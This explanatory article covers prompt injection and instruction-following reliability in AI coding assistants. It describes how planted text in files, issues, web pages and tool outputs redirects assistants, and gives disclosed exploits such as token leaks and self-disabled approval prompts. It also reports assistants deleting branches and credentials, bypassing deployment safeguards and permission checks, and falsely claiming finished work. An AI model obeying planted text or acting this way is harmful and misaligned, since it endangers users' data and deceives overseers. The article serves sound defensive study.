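# Prompt injection and instruction-following reliability in AI coding assistants

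## What a coding assistant reads and whose instructions it should follow

An AI coding assistant is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit code, run commands and use other tools. Two of the best known are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the assistant takes one action after another until it finishes or needs an answer. Along the way it reads a lot of text that the programmer did not write and may never have seen, such as source files, documentation, error messages and web pages.

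Some of that text contains instructions. Most are ones the programmer would want the assistant to follow, such as a note on how to run the tests. Others come from people who have no authority to direct the work. Prompt injection occurs when text that a model reads makes it act against the instructions of the people it should obey. An assistant has to resist this while still carrying out the instructions it should follow. This is difficult in large part because wanted and unwanted instructions look alike and reach the assistant in the same way.

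### One bug fix, item by item

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a page of documentation for Claude Code, traces a session in which a user asks for a fix to a login bug. The context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, grows with each item added. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Anthropic describes the counts as representative, so they are useful mainly for comparing proportions.

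| Stage | What enters the context | Tokens | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user types | System prompt | 4,200 | Anthropic |
| | Notes saved in earlier sessions | 680 | The model |
| | Details of the computer, names of connected tools, one-line descriptions of skills | 850 | Software, tool makers, skill authors |
| | Two rule files, one personal and one for the project | 2,120 | The user and the project's developers |
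| The request | The user's message | 45 | The user |
| The work | Four source files | 6,900 | Whoever wrote the code |
| | Two further rules that apply to those files | 670 | The project's developers |
| | Search results | 600 | Whoever wrote the code |
| | An explanation of the bug and edits to two files | 1,800 | The model |
| | Reports from a formatting program | 220 | Software |
| | Output of the test run | 1,200 | Software |
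| The end | Summary for the user | 400 | The model |

The user's request is 45 of roughly 19,700 tokens, or about 0.23%. Source files, search results and test output make up 44%.

The system prompt contains the maker's standing instructions on how to use tools, behave and format answers. A rule file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a file in a repository where developers describe how assistants should work on the project, including build commands, naming conventions and things to avoid. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads only a short description of each skill at the start of a session and adds the full text to the context when it is needed.

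Most of the text that follows the user's message arrives through tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's assistant. The model cannot open a file by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request to, for example, run a command in a certain folder. The surrounding software carries out the request and appends the output, called the tool result, to everything the model had before. The model then runs again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and a single request can set off hundreds of calls. Each new input normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence from the second file the model read is still there when it writes its summary, unless the session has grown so long that the software condensed it.

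Now suppose someone has left a comment in one of the four source files, a module that the login code imports, asking any AI that reads it to include the word "marigold" in its summary. The user wants the bug fixed and a plain account of what changed. The terminal shows the user a one-line notice that the assistant read the file, but only the model receives the file's 1,100 tokens of content, including the comment. If "marigold" appears in the summary, a stranger has used the file to change the assistant's behaviour. This change is trivial, but a request to alter a line of code or run a command would have arrived the same way.

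### One sequence of tokens, with labels

According to Bolin, Codex sends OpenAI's server a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, in decreasing order of priority, are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks system, developer and user messages in the same order and has a further role for tool results. By default, tool results and quoted text in any message have no authority.

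By the time the model runs, the list has become one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each role begins and ends. The software controls those markers, so whoever wrote the marigold comment cannot normally relabel a file's contents as a message from the user. But no component checks that an instruction came from a source entitled to give one before the model acts on it. Inside the model, the ranking has force only because training has produced a tendency to obey text under one marker and treat text under another as information. Permission prompts and sandboxes can stop an action after the model requests it, but they do not affect which text the model treats as an instruction. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the root cause architectural because the developer's requests, the files in the workspace and live data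 from outside all enter as a single stream.

A rule file's role in the conversation doesn't reliably show who wrote it. Anthropic says Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, although the user may not have written any of it. Codex gathers "user instructions" from several places into a message with the user role, and InfoQ (2026), summarising Bolin's post, names AGENTS.md among the inputs. Anyone who can get a change into the rule file can therefore give the assistant instructions labelled as the user's. The user role also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the file. Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration", and it points users who need a firm block to a hook, which is ordinary code that runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

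### Why a model acts on a sentence in a file

After only its first stage of training, a language model continues text rather than following instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that such a model may respond to a simple arithmetic question with another one. Developers then train the model further on conversations in which a useful response follows a request, and they reward it for doing what the request asks. They also want the model to learn to treat text under the user marker as a command and text under the tool marker as material for carrying out that command.

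In ordinary conversations, though, the marker and the style of the text coincide. Text under the user marker also reads like a user's, with questions and commands addressed to the model. A model trained on these examples could get nearly all of them right by responding to anything phrased as a request and mostly ignoring the marker, and those examples would never correct it. Developers can add training on conflicts between sources, known as training on an instruction hierarchy, but this has to overcome the same habit of responding to requests that made the model useful.

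That account is an inference from how the training works. The closest measurement comes from Ye and colleagues, who built probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each of five role markers, so that only the marker differed. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool marker. If the marker determined the role the model assigned, the estimated probability of "user" should have dropped to about zero. In four open models it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never passed 20%.

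The measure also correlated with behaviour. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file by planting a request in a web page. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probes rated the planted request least like user text, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text.

Ye and colleagues conclude that role boundaries do not survive inside the model, which goes somewhat further than their data. They probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. In another experiment, plain planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the OpenAI models they tried. They attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns rather than any grasp of who is speaking. If they are right, the harmless marigold comment is a hard case, because it resembles no known attack and a defence based on recognising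 attacks would have little to detect.

### Prompt injection and what it is not

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he told GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions and output a taunt, and the model output the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning to the directions. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He based it on SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input.

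The best protection against SQL injection is to send the command and the data as separate parameters, and Willison hoped for something similar in language models. A reader told him that one OpenAI model already accepted instruction and input in separate fields but was still vulnerable to prompt injection. In April 2023 Willison added that such a solution looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

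Goodside's case is direct prompt injection, in which text in the user's own message overrides the instructions of whoever built the application. In 2023 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, described indirect prompt injection, in which the overriding text is in content that an application retrieves while working for someone else. The marigold comment is an example, and it overrides the instructions of the user who asked for a bug fix. Text that a user attaches or pastes without reading falls between the two, though Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts it as indirect. The assistants it examined put attached files and web pages in a message before the user's typed request, so the model processed a contaminated attachment before the question.

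In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who tries to get round the rules, usually to obtain something the model's maker forbids. Unit 42 treats such misuse separately, but Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the system prompt. The distinction matters in practice for coding assistants because the user in an indirect injection suspects nothing, and the assistant is working with that user's files and credentials.

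Malicious code can do damage without any model. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned project configuration file run code before the user had seen the dialog about trusting the folder. They group it with attacks that succeed because assistants cannot tell trusted text from untrusted. That seems wrong, or at least imprecise, since no model had to read anything for the code to run. The remedies are also those of ordinary software. Anthropic writes that Claude Code holds back some of a repository's settings until the user accepts the folder. The marigold comment, by contrast, has an effect only when a model reads it, because compilers skip comments.

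An assistant can also fail to follow instructions without any outsider being involved. It may write two hundred words when the user asked for a fifty-word summary, or change the tests when the project's rule file forbids it. Sometimes the instruction is no longer in the assistant's context. Anthropic notes that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear when the software condenses a long session. The result of such a failure can look just like that of an attack. An assistant that deletes the wrong file may have obeyed a planted comment or misread the user, and finding out which requires a record of its context.

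### The README that the assistant should obey

Users sometimes want a coding assistant to follow instructions it finds in files. For example, a README, the introductory document at the top of most repositories, may contain the line "run the setup script first". The user did not write that line, and it reaches the model as a tool result, so it is formally an instruction found in data. A user who asks for a bug fix will usually still want the assistant to follow it, because the tests may not run otherwise. A rule that treated everything in files as information and nothing as instruction would deal with the marigold comment, but it would also exclude the README line. It would exclude a code comment warning that two functions must change together, too, which a programmer would want the assistant to notice.

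OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives tool results no authority of their own, but a user can delegate authority to them, even implicitly. A user who asks for a new feature implies that the assistant should act in line with AGENTS and README files "as well as relevant code comments". The model has to judge how far this authority extends. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. The model should also consider where the text came from. An AGENTS.md file in the working directory probably deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

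In the bug fix, this means the assistant should run a setup script that installs the project's usual dependencies, but ask first if the script would also change settings elsewhere on the machine. The assistant should not act on the marigold comment, which has nothing to do with the login bug. If the same request were in the project's rule file, the assistant should follow it as a team convention, because a team might well use a marker word to identify summaries written by AI. The two cases differ in who could have put the request there and what the user knows about it, and a model can learn little of that from the wording.

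Even when a user explicitly tells an assistant to follow a source, the assistant should not follow everything in it. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has tampered with the page so that some steps weaken account security. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask for confirmation.

This policy is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part to the model, which has to estimate what is "clearly unrelated" or "low risk" while reading text whose author may be trying to sway it. OpenAI asks developers to help by telling the model how far it can trust each tool and how much of the tool's output the user is aware of, and it acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the spec. Even a careful human would have little evidence for judging a repository that the user had just cloned from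 a stranger, since an honest project and a hostile one can have the same setup line in the README.

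## How reliably assistants follow instructions when nobody is attacking

Assistants break instructions fairly often without any attacker, so a count of injection failures means little without that background rate. In the login bug example, suppose the project's rule file forbids changes to existing tests. Late in a long session, the assistant may edit a test because it has in effect forgotten the rule. If the user also says to get the tests passing by any means, the assistant has to choose between the user and the file, and may choose wrongly. It may also misjudge an action's effects, for example by running a reset script on a database that it believes is a private copy but that the whole team uses. Or it may fix the bug correctly and then delete some old branches that nobody mentioned. Researchers call this last case an overeager action, meaning one that the assistant takes to help the user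 but that goes beyond what the user authorised.

A reminder might prevent the forgetting, but it would not help with the shared database. Most studies record only whether the assistant followed a rule, so their figures usually combine these failures.

### Rules in a rule file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested whether rule files help. The researchers built 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. They ran four pairings of assistant and model with the developers' file, with a file the assistant had generated, and with no file. They also ran 300 older tasks from popular repositories that had no rule file. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the generated files lowered it by 0.5 to 2 points, but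 these differences were all small enough to be chance. Generated files raised costs by 20% or more, and developers' files by up to 19%.

Assistants generally followed the instructions in the files, so disobedience does not explain the lack of benefit. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, assistants used uv 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounted for much of the extra cost.

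Using a named tool is about the easiest instruction to follow, though. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tried to check every rule that leaves a trace in the code. They collected 621 versions of rule files from 268 repositories and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while those files were in effect. A language model extracted the rules and wrote a script to check each one. The study found at least one commit to check for 2,053 rules, and on average assistants followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to.

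Hardly any rule had a compliance rate near 60%. Assistants followed 54.4% of the rules every time, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% some of the time. This split is partly due to small samples, since half the rules had three commits or fewer and a quarter had only one. But among rules with at least five commits, assistants still followed 86.2% either always or never.

The scripts are a bigger worry, because when one of the researchers read 94 of them, only 71.3% checked their rule correctly. The most common fault was to require the exact file name or value that the rule gave as an example. Such a script can fail a compliant commit every time, so the share of rules "never" kept is probably too high. Other errors make compliance look higher than it is, because most of the scripts report success when they find nothing relevant. The 59.8% could be too high or too low. It also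 leaves out most rules about process, since an instruction such as "run the linter" leaves nothing in the files to inspect.

Two differences remained after Voria and colleagues excluded rules with little evidence. Assistants followed rules about how to write code more often than rules about testing (63.6% against 49.2%), and Copilot followed more of its rules than Claude Code did (66.0% against 52.2%). The two assistants worked in different projects under different rules, so the second comparison isn't a fair ranking.

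### Twenty rules at once

Rule files tend to be long. Voria and colleagues extracted an average of 24 candidate instructions per file, and *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a survey of 1,867 repositories in which files grew by 226% over their lifetime and older instructions were the least likely to be removed. Small lapse rates add up over that many rules. If an assistant follows each of 20 rules in 98% of sessions, and the lapses are independent, it follows all 20 in about 67% of sessions (0.98²⁰) and breaks at least one in the other third. At 95% per rule, it follows all 20 in about 36% of sessions.

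*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks in which instructions came from several places at once, including the system prompt, the user, rule files and skills. Each task had a list of yes-or-no checks, 33 on average, which three language models marked from a full record of the session. The tested models passed 80% to 86% of the individual checks but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. These models are now about a year old, so the figures are out of date, but the gap between the two rates is what matters here.

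The gap between the share of checks passed and the share of tasks completed perfectly is much smaller than it would be if lapses were independent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of checks. With independent lapses, it would have completed a 33-check task perfectly about 0.6% of the time, but it completed 28% of tasks perfectly. Its lapses cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. Differences in task difficulty would produce some of that clustering, as would tasks where few of the checks applied.

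The 67% figure is therefore a reference point, not a forecast. If we know only that an assistant keeps each of 20 rules 98% of the time, the chance that it keeps all of them could be anywhere from 60%, if lapses never coincide, to 98%, if they always do. The 98% case is plausible. For example, if the software fails to load the rule file in one session out of fifty, all the rules fail together in that session.

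Rule failures are also not independent from one session to the next. An assistant that always follows 19 rules and never follows the twentieth averages 95% compliance, yet it breaks a rule in every session. The all-or-nothing pattern that Voria and colleagues found suggests this is common. This is partly good news, because a developer can spot a rule that always fails much more easily than one that fails one time in fifty, and can then rewrite it or enforce it with ordinary code.

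Models can also fix many of their mistakes. When Ding and colleagues told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again, the share of tasks they completed perfectly rose by 7 to 17 percentage points.

### Long sessions

Most of the models in OctoBench did worse as the number of turns grew, with Claude Opus 4.5 the exception. This doesn't show that the models forgot their instructions, because harder tasks also take more turns. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) offers more direct evidence because it tracks compliance with one instruction through a session. With each additional function the assistant wrote, the odds that it complied fell by about 5.6% on average. If compliance started at 98%, it would fall to roughly 94% after 20 functions. However, the decline was not steady, and the researchers noticed it while exploring their data rather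 than setting out to test for it. None of the four features of file structure they did set out to test made a difference of comparable size.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a kind of failure that its developers saw consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. For example, an assistant whose system prompt tells it to run the tests after every edit does so for the first few turns and then stops. Their remedy is a short reminder that the software inserts when it detects a relevant situation, since repeating the whole system prompt every few turns wastes tokens.

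Newer models rarely lose track of the task itself. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), assistants built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, and between 96% and 100% of their work still served the original request. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its own initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the work, mostly for good reasons, such as work approved after it wrote the plan. When assistants did go wrong, they departed from the plan or broke a rule about process. This may be because everything in a session reminds the assistant of the goal, whereas a rule about one folder might not come up for hours.

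Sometimes the instruction is missing because the software has condensed the session, a step known as compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examines a session in which the model had settled on a method that did exactly what the user wanted. That decision was lost in compaction, and the assistant then behaved differently. A single case can't show how often this happens, but training a model to follow instructions would not help it follow one it can no longer see.

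### Rules that conflict

Ding and colleagues also built 32 tasks that each contained one deliberate contradiction. When the user's message clashed with the project's documentation, models followed the user in 67% to 96% of cases. When the system prompt clashed with the documentation, they followed the system prompt in 61% to 94%. Neither the user nor the system prompt clearly prevailed when the two clashed with each other. The system prompt should normally prevail under a ranking like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, but none of the eight models followed the system prompt in much more than 60% of these cases.

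Instructions can also conflict within a single file, where ranking sources doesn't help. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four assistants a 278-word rule file and had them extend small web applications. The file included an instruction to add idempotency keys (labels that let a server recognise a repeated request) and another to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't ask for keys, a conflict Dhuri had not planned. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) followed the task. Codex CLI added the keys, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that everything was finished and all tests passed. The tests it had written did pass, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

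Codex CLI stayed at 100% with an equally long file that lacked those rules, so length was not the cause. It is debatable whether Codex CLI made a mistake, since the hidden tests reflected Dhuri's own view of which line should take precedence. The sample is also small. Each combination was run once, and all 11 misleading reports came from four repositories.

Some of the worst results involve rules that require an assistant to refuse work. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four pairings of assistant and model on open-source projects' policies about AI-written contributions. On their own, the assistants opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so they usually never saw the rule. But quoting a ban word for word changed little. Three pairings still never refused the work, and the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, refused 10% of the time. Assistants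 complied much more often with rules requiring disclosure of AI use, and two pairings reached 76% and 77% when the researchers quoted the rule. Unlike refusing, disclosing AI use doesn't prevent an assistant from doing what the user asked.

### Doing more than the user asked

Anthropic keeps an internal log of things that go wrong when its assistant acts on its own, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from it. The assistant deleted remote git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, which it distinguishes from honest mistakes about what an action would affect.

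In practice, it is hard to tell whether an assistant misread a request or chose to do more than it asked, because both can produce the same commands. In one case adapted from the log, a user asked the assistant to "clean up old branches", and it listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those matching a pattern and issued a delete command. The model may have misread the request as covering the remote copies, or it may have decided that a thorough clean-up ought to include them.

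*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four assistants and six models in about 7,500 sessions. The sessions drew on 500 scenarios, each with a harmless request and a safe way to fulfil it. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five.

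Rates of overeager action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and the software around the model mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios inside Claude Code with approval checks off, but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an assistant that tends to ask before continuing. The high figures are probably somewhat inflated, because when people re-marked 50 runs, they cleared about a quarter of those the automatic marking had flagged. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was also among the types flagged most often.

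Telling an assistant what it is authorised to do reduces overeager acts, though by how much is unclear. In 76 paired scenarios, removing an explicit statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of overeager acts from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. When Qu and colleagues varied other features of the scenarios at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager acts in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it generated its scenarios to elicit them. Neither study measures how often such acts occur in ordinary work.

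### What developers see in their own use

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test closer to ordinary work. The company took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the model being tested write a new one. Another model simulated the results of tool calls, and an automated monitor graded the tested model's behaviour. The monitor's severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at that level or above (0.063% of tasks), against 73 (0.135%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Milder flags, often for overstated confidence or success, were far more common, at 13.62% for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

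The serious cases closely resemble Anthropic's. In one, a user asked to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch, and the model rewrote the deployment script to bypass a safeguard that allowed only the main branch. In another, the application rejected fake test users, so the model created the memberships directly in the database. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish and a tendency to assume that anything the user has not clearly forbidden is allowed.

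Some of the halving may have occurred because the monitor detected less. It judges a model largely by its written reasoning, and the same document reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the older model, but the improvement was slightly larger when tasks where either model showed this awareness were excluded.

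These low rates also depend on how often a task runs into an obstacle. In a separate test that began just after the model had hit an obstacle, such as a denied login, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. The stakes in that test were mostly low, and OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards.

Anthropic gives fewer figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that in automated audits the model was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. It was also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. In internal use, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also occasionally started helper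 agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a long session can contain hundreds of completions, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's rate per task.

A new model can also change which instructions work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers a model released in November 2026, gives advice on turns that end before the work is done, approval rules, caution that builds up, and instructions written for earlier models. A team that has tuned its rule file to one model may have to test it again on the next.

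### Why the outcome rarely shows the cause

Coding assistants sometimes use secret tokens they find, even when nobody has planted an instruction to do so. In an OpenAI simulation, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In one of Dhuri's tests, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without a rule file. An instruction planted in a bug report could cause the same behavior, so a company that discovers it can't tell from the behavior alone whether there was an attack.

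The cause of a dangerous command hardly matters for stopping the damage, since Anthropic's action classifier blocks the command whatever prompted it, but the repair depends heavily on the cause. After an injection, someone has to find the planted text and work out what else has read it. If the assistant forgot a rule, the team needs to add a reminder or a hook. If it was overeager, the team needs to narrow its permissions.

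Asking an assistant to explain its own failure is not much use. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses users who believe that Claude has been quietly sabotaging their machine-learning projects, and argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model asked why it deleted a file will produce a plausible explanation from whatever is in its context, but the real cause may have been lost during compaction. Breunig points out that the users' suspicion was not absurd, because Anthropic had built safeguards into an earlier model, Fable 5, that limited its help with AI research without telling the user. Anthropic withdrew them after criticism. An unexplained failure can therefore result from a restriction the developer built in, as well as from an attack or an ordinary mistake.

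Finding a planted instruction in the session record doesn't prove that it caused the assistant's mistake, because the assistant may have ignored it and made the mistake independently. The best evidence comes from running the same task many times from the same starting point, with and without the suspect text. If the assistant deletes the branch in 60 of 100 runs with the text and 5 of 100 without it, the text explains most of the deletions. If the counts are 6 and 5, it explains very little. Researchers can make this comparison in a test, but it is often impossible after a real incident, because the repository and the web pages have changed since and the software may have kept only a summary of what the model read.

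## The routes by which outside text reaches the assistant

The routes by which outside text reaches an assistant differ mainly in who can write to them and in how readily the assistant treats the text as an instruction. On a developer's own machine, the route makes little difference to the possible damage, because the assistant has the developer's files and credentials however the text arrived. Who could have supplied the text depends on the route, and an investigator can usually work this out even when nobody can reconstruct what the assistant read.

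| Route | Who can write the text | When the assistant reads it | Usual level of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule files | The repository's owner and anyone whose change the owner accepts | At the start of a session, or when it opens files that a rule covers | Similar to the user's own message |
| Source files and READMEs | The same people, plus the authors of any copied code | When it opens the file | Information, though it follows some setup notes |
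| Issues, pull requests and comments | Anyone with an account, if the project is public | When the user asks about them, or when software passes them on | Information, or a request if the software puts them in the prompt |
| Web pages and documentation | Anyone who can publish or alter a page | After a search or a followed link | Low |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool | Before it uses the tool | Close to a standing instruction |
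| Tool results | Anyone whose data the tool returns | After the tool call | Information |
| Skills and plugins | The publisher | A short description first, the rest when needed | Instructions to follow |
| Program output | The program's authors, and people whose data it handles | After it runs a command | Information, but it usually acts on errors |

An assistant running unattended in an automated pipeline can receive outside text by any of these routes, and it often has access to more valuable credentials.

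### A survey of attacks and how it chose its studies

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) classifies attacks by delivery, modality and propagation. Delivery is how the text arrives, which can be directly from the person typing, indirectly through a repository, documentation or the web, or through the protocols that connect tools. Modality is the form the attack takes. Most attacks use plain language, but some rely on the meaning of code without stating any command, and others use images, audio or video. Propagation is whether the attack ends after one interaction, persists by changing the assistant's settings or saved memory, or spreads to other repositories and agents.

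In these terms, the marigold comment is an indirect, repository-based, plain-language attack that ends after one interaction. If it also caused the assistant to copy its request into the project's rule file, it would be persistent.

The scheme fits some routes badly. It puts READMEs under documentation, although the same people can change a README and the code next to it. Its list of delivery routes has no entry for skills, which the survey discusses separately, or for the output of a running program.

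Maloyan and Namiot searched the preprint server arXiv and the libraries of three computer science publishers for studies from January 2024 to December 2025. They kept 78 of the 183 results. Each study had to concern language models that use tools or outside data and present a new attack, defence or evaluation. It also had to be peer-reviewed or come from an established venue or preprint server, so anything on arXiv met this last condition.

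The survey reports the results of this process inconsistently. Its abstract dates the 78 studies to 2021–2026 and counts 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while its introduction counts 31 and 12. One of its three main sources of figures is a technical report by an independent researcher, which a search of those libraries would not normally find. Maloyan and Namiot did not rerun any experiments. They report that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, but they rate only five platforms, and no whole number out of five gives 73%. The survey is useful for listing what can happen but much less useful for estimating how often it happens.

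### Files in the repository

Rule files reach the model labelled as the user's instructions, so the user's protection is control over who can change them. This control works reasonably well in a company's own repository, where colleagues review changes, but a developer who clones a stranger's project gets whatever rule file the stranger wrote.

Source files have less standing, but researchers have shown that text in them can still do damage. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on IDEsaster, a set of more than 30 vulnerabilities that the researcher Ari Marzouk had found over six months in AI code editors and extensions. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. The attacks combined injected text with legitimate editor features to leak data or run code, and several worked in some form against every product Marzouk tested. Only 24 of the vulnerabilities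 had entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, so Maloyan and Namiot's figure of "over 30 CVEs" is slightly too high.

Because of a flaw in Copilot, text in an issue or a code comment could lead the assistant to change its own settings so that it no longer asked the user before acting. Any later injection could then run commands silently. The approval prompts had been a real safeguard, but Copilot had write access to the file that controlled them. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed the flaw by requiring an explicit action from the user to turn on automatic approval.

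Another flaw affected Claude Code when it reviewed untrusted code or handled data from outside systems. An attacker could have used the flaw to send API keys and other sensitive data from a developer's machine to an outside server without the developer's approval, according to *Claude Code*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red. Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June 2025.

### Issues and pull requests

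Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change with a description) on a public project. A developer who asks an assistant to fix a reported bug is therefore asking it to read a stranger's text closely and act on part of it. Developers can't reliably check an issue by reading it first, because the page may not show all the text the model receives.

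Sometimes the software gives the assistant outside text as a request. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found a case of this in Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment, and named it RoguePilot. When a developer opened a Codespace from an issue, the software immediately prompted Copilot with the issue's description. Orca showed that hidden text in the issue could make Copilot leak an access token with read and write rights to the repository, which was enough to take it over. Microsoft patched the flaw after Orca reported it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

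Orca recommends that vendors stop prompting assistants automatically with text from issues. That seems right, because better training would not have helped much here. A model trained to obey the user and ignore instructions in tool results could still have followed the instructions in the issue, since the software put the stranger's text where the user's request normally goes.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) describes an attack on Azure DevOps, another Microsoft platform for managing code. Text hidden in a pull request description could manipulate a reviewer's assistant into retrieving sensitive data. The assistant acts with the reviewer's permissions, which often cover other projects that the person proposing the change may not be able to access.

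### Web pages and documentation

An assistant that searches the web chooses many of the pages it opens, so the user may not know which sites contributed to an answer. An attacker can publish a page and hope that it appears in search results, or alter documentation that developers already rely on. Altering documentation is harder to do but also harder to notice. A programmer who asks the assistant to install a library generally wants it to follow the library's official instructions, which may include commands.

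Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* tested prompt injection through web pages on OpenHands, an open-source coding assistant. The researcher judged that an injection would probably succeed once the assistant reached an attacker's site, whether through a search or a harmless-looking link. In one demonstration, OpenHands ran commands from a web page. People who run OpenHands locally are advised to keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, but the researcher points out that any code and secrets inside the sandbox are still exposed. The demonstration dates from 2025 and covers one assistant, so it shows that this route worked but is little evidence of how current models would respond.

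### External tools and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. The program on the other end, called a server, can offer read-only data, reusable prompts, and tools that the model can ask to run. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the assistant's software requests a list of tools from the server and can then include them in the model's context. The list may vary with the permissions on the request, so a user who inspects a server may not see everything that a colleague's assistant will read.

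A tool's description and its results usually have different authors. For example, the maker of a server that reads GitHub issues writes the tool descriptions, but the results contain whatever the public typed into the issues. A server can therefore deliver hostile text even if its maker is honest, as happens in the Azure DevOps case. Checking the maker's reputation helps only with the descriptions.

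Tool descriptions are a problem in their own right because the model cannot use a tool well without following its maker's account of when to call it and what to supply. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, implementers are to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. The rules also state that the protocol cannot enforce this.

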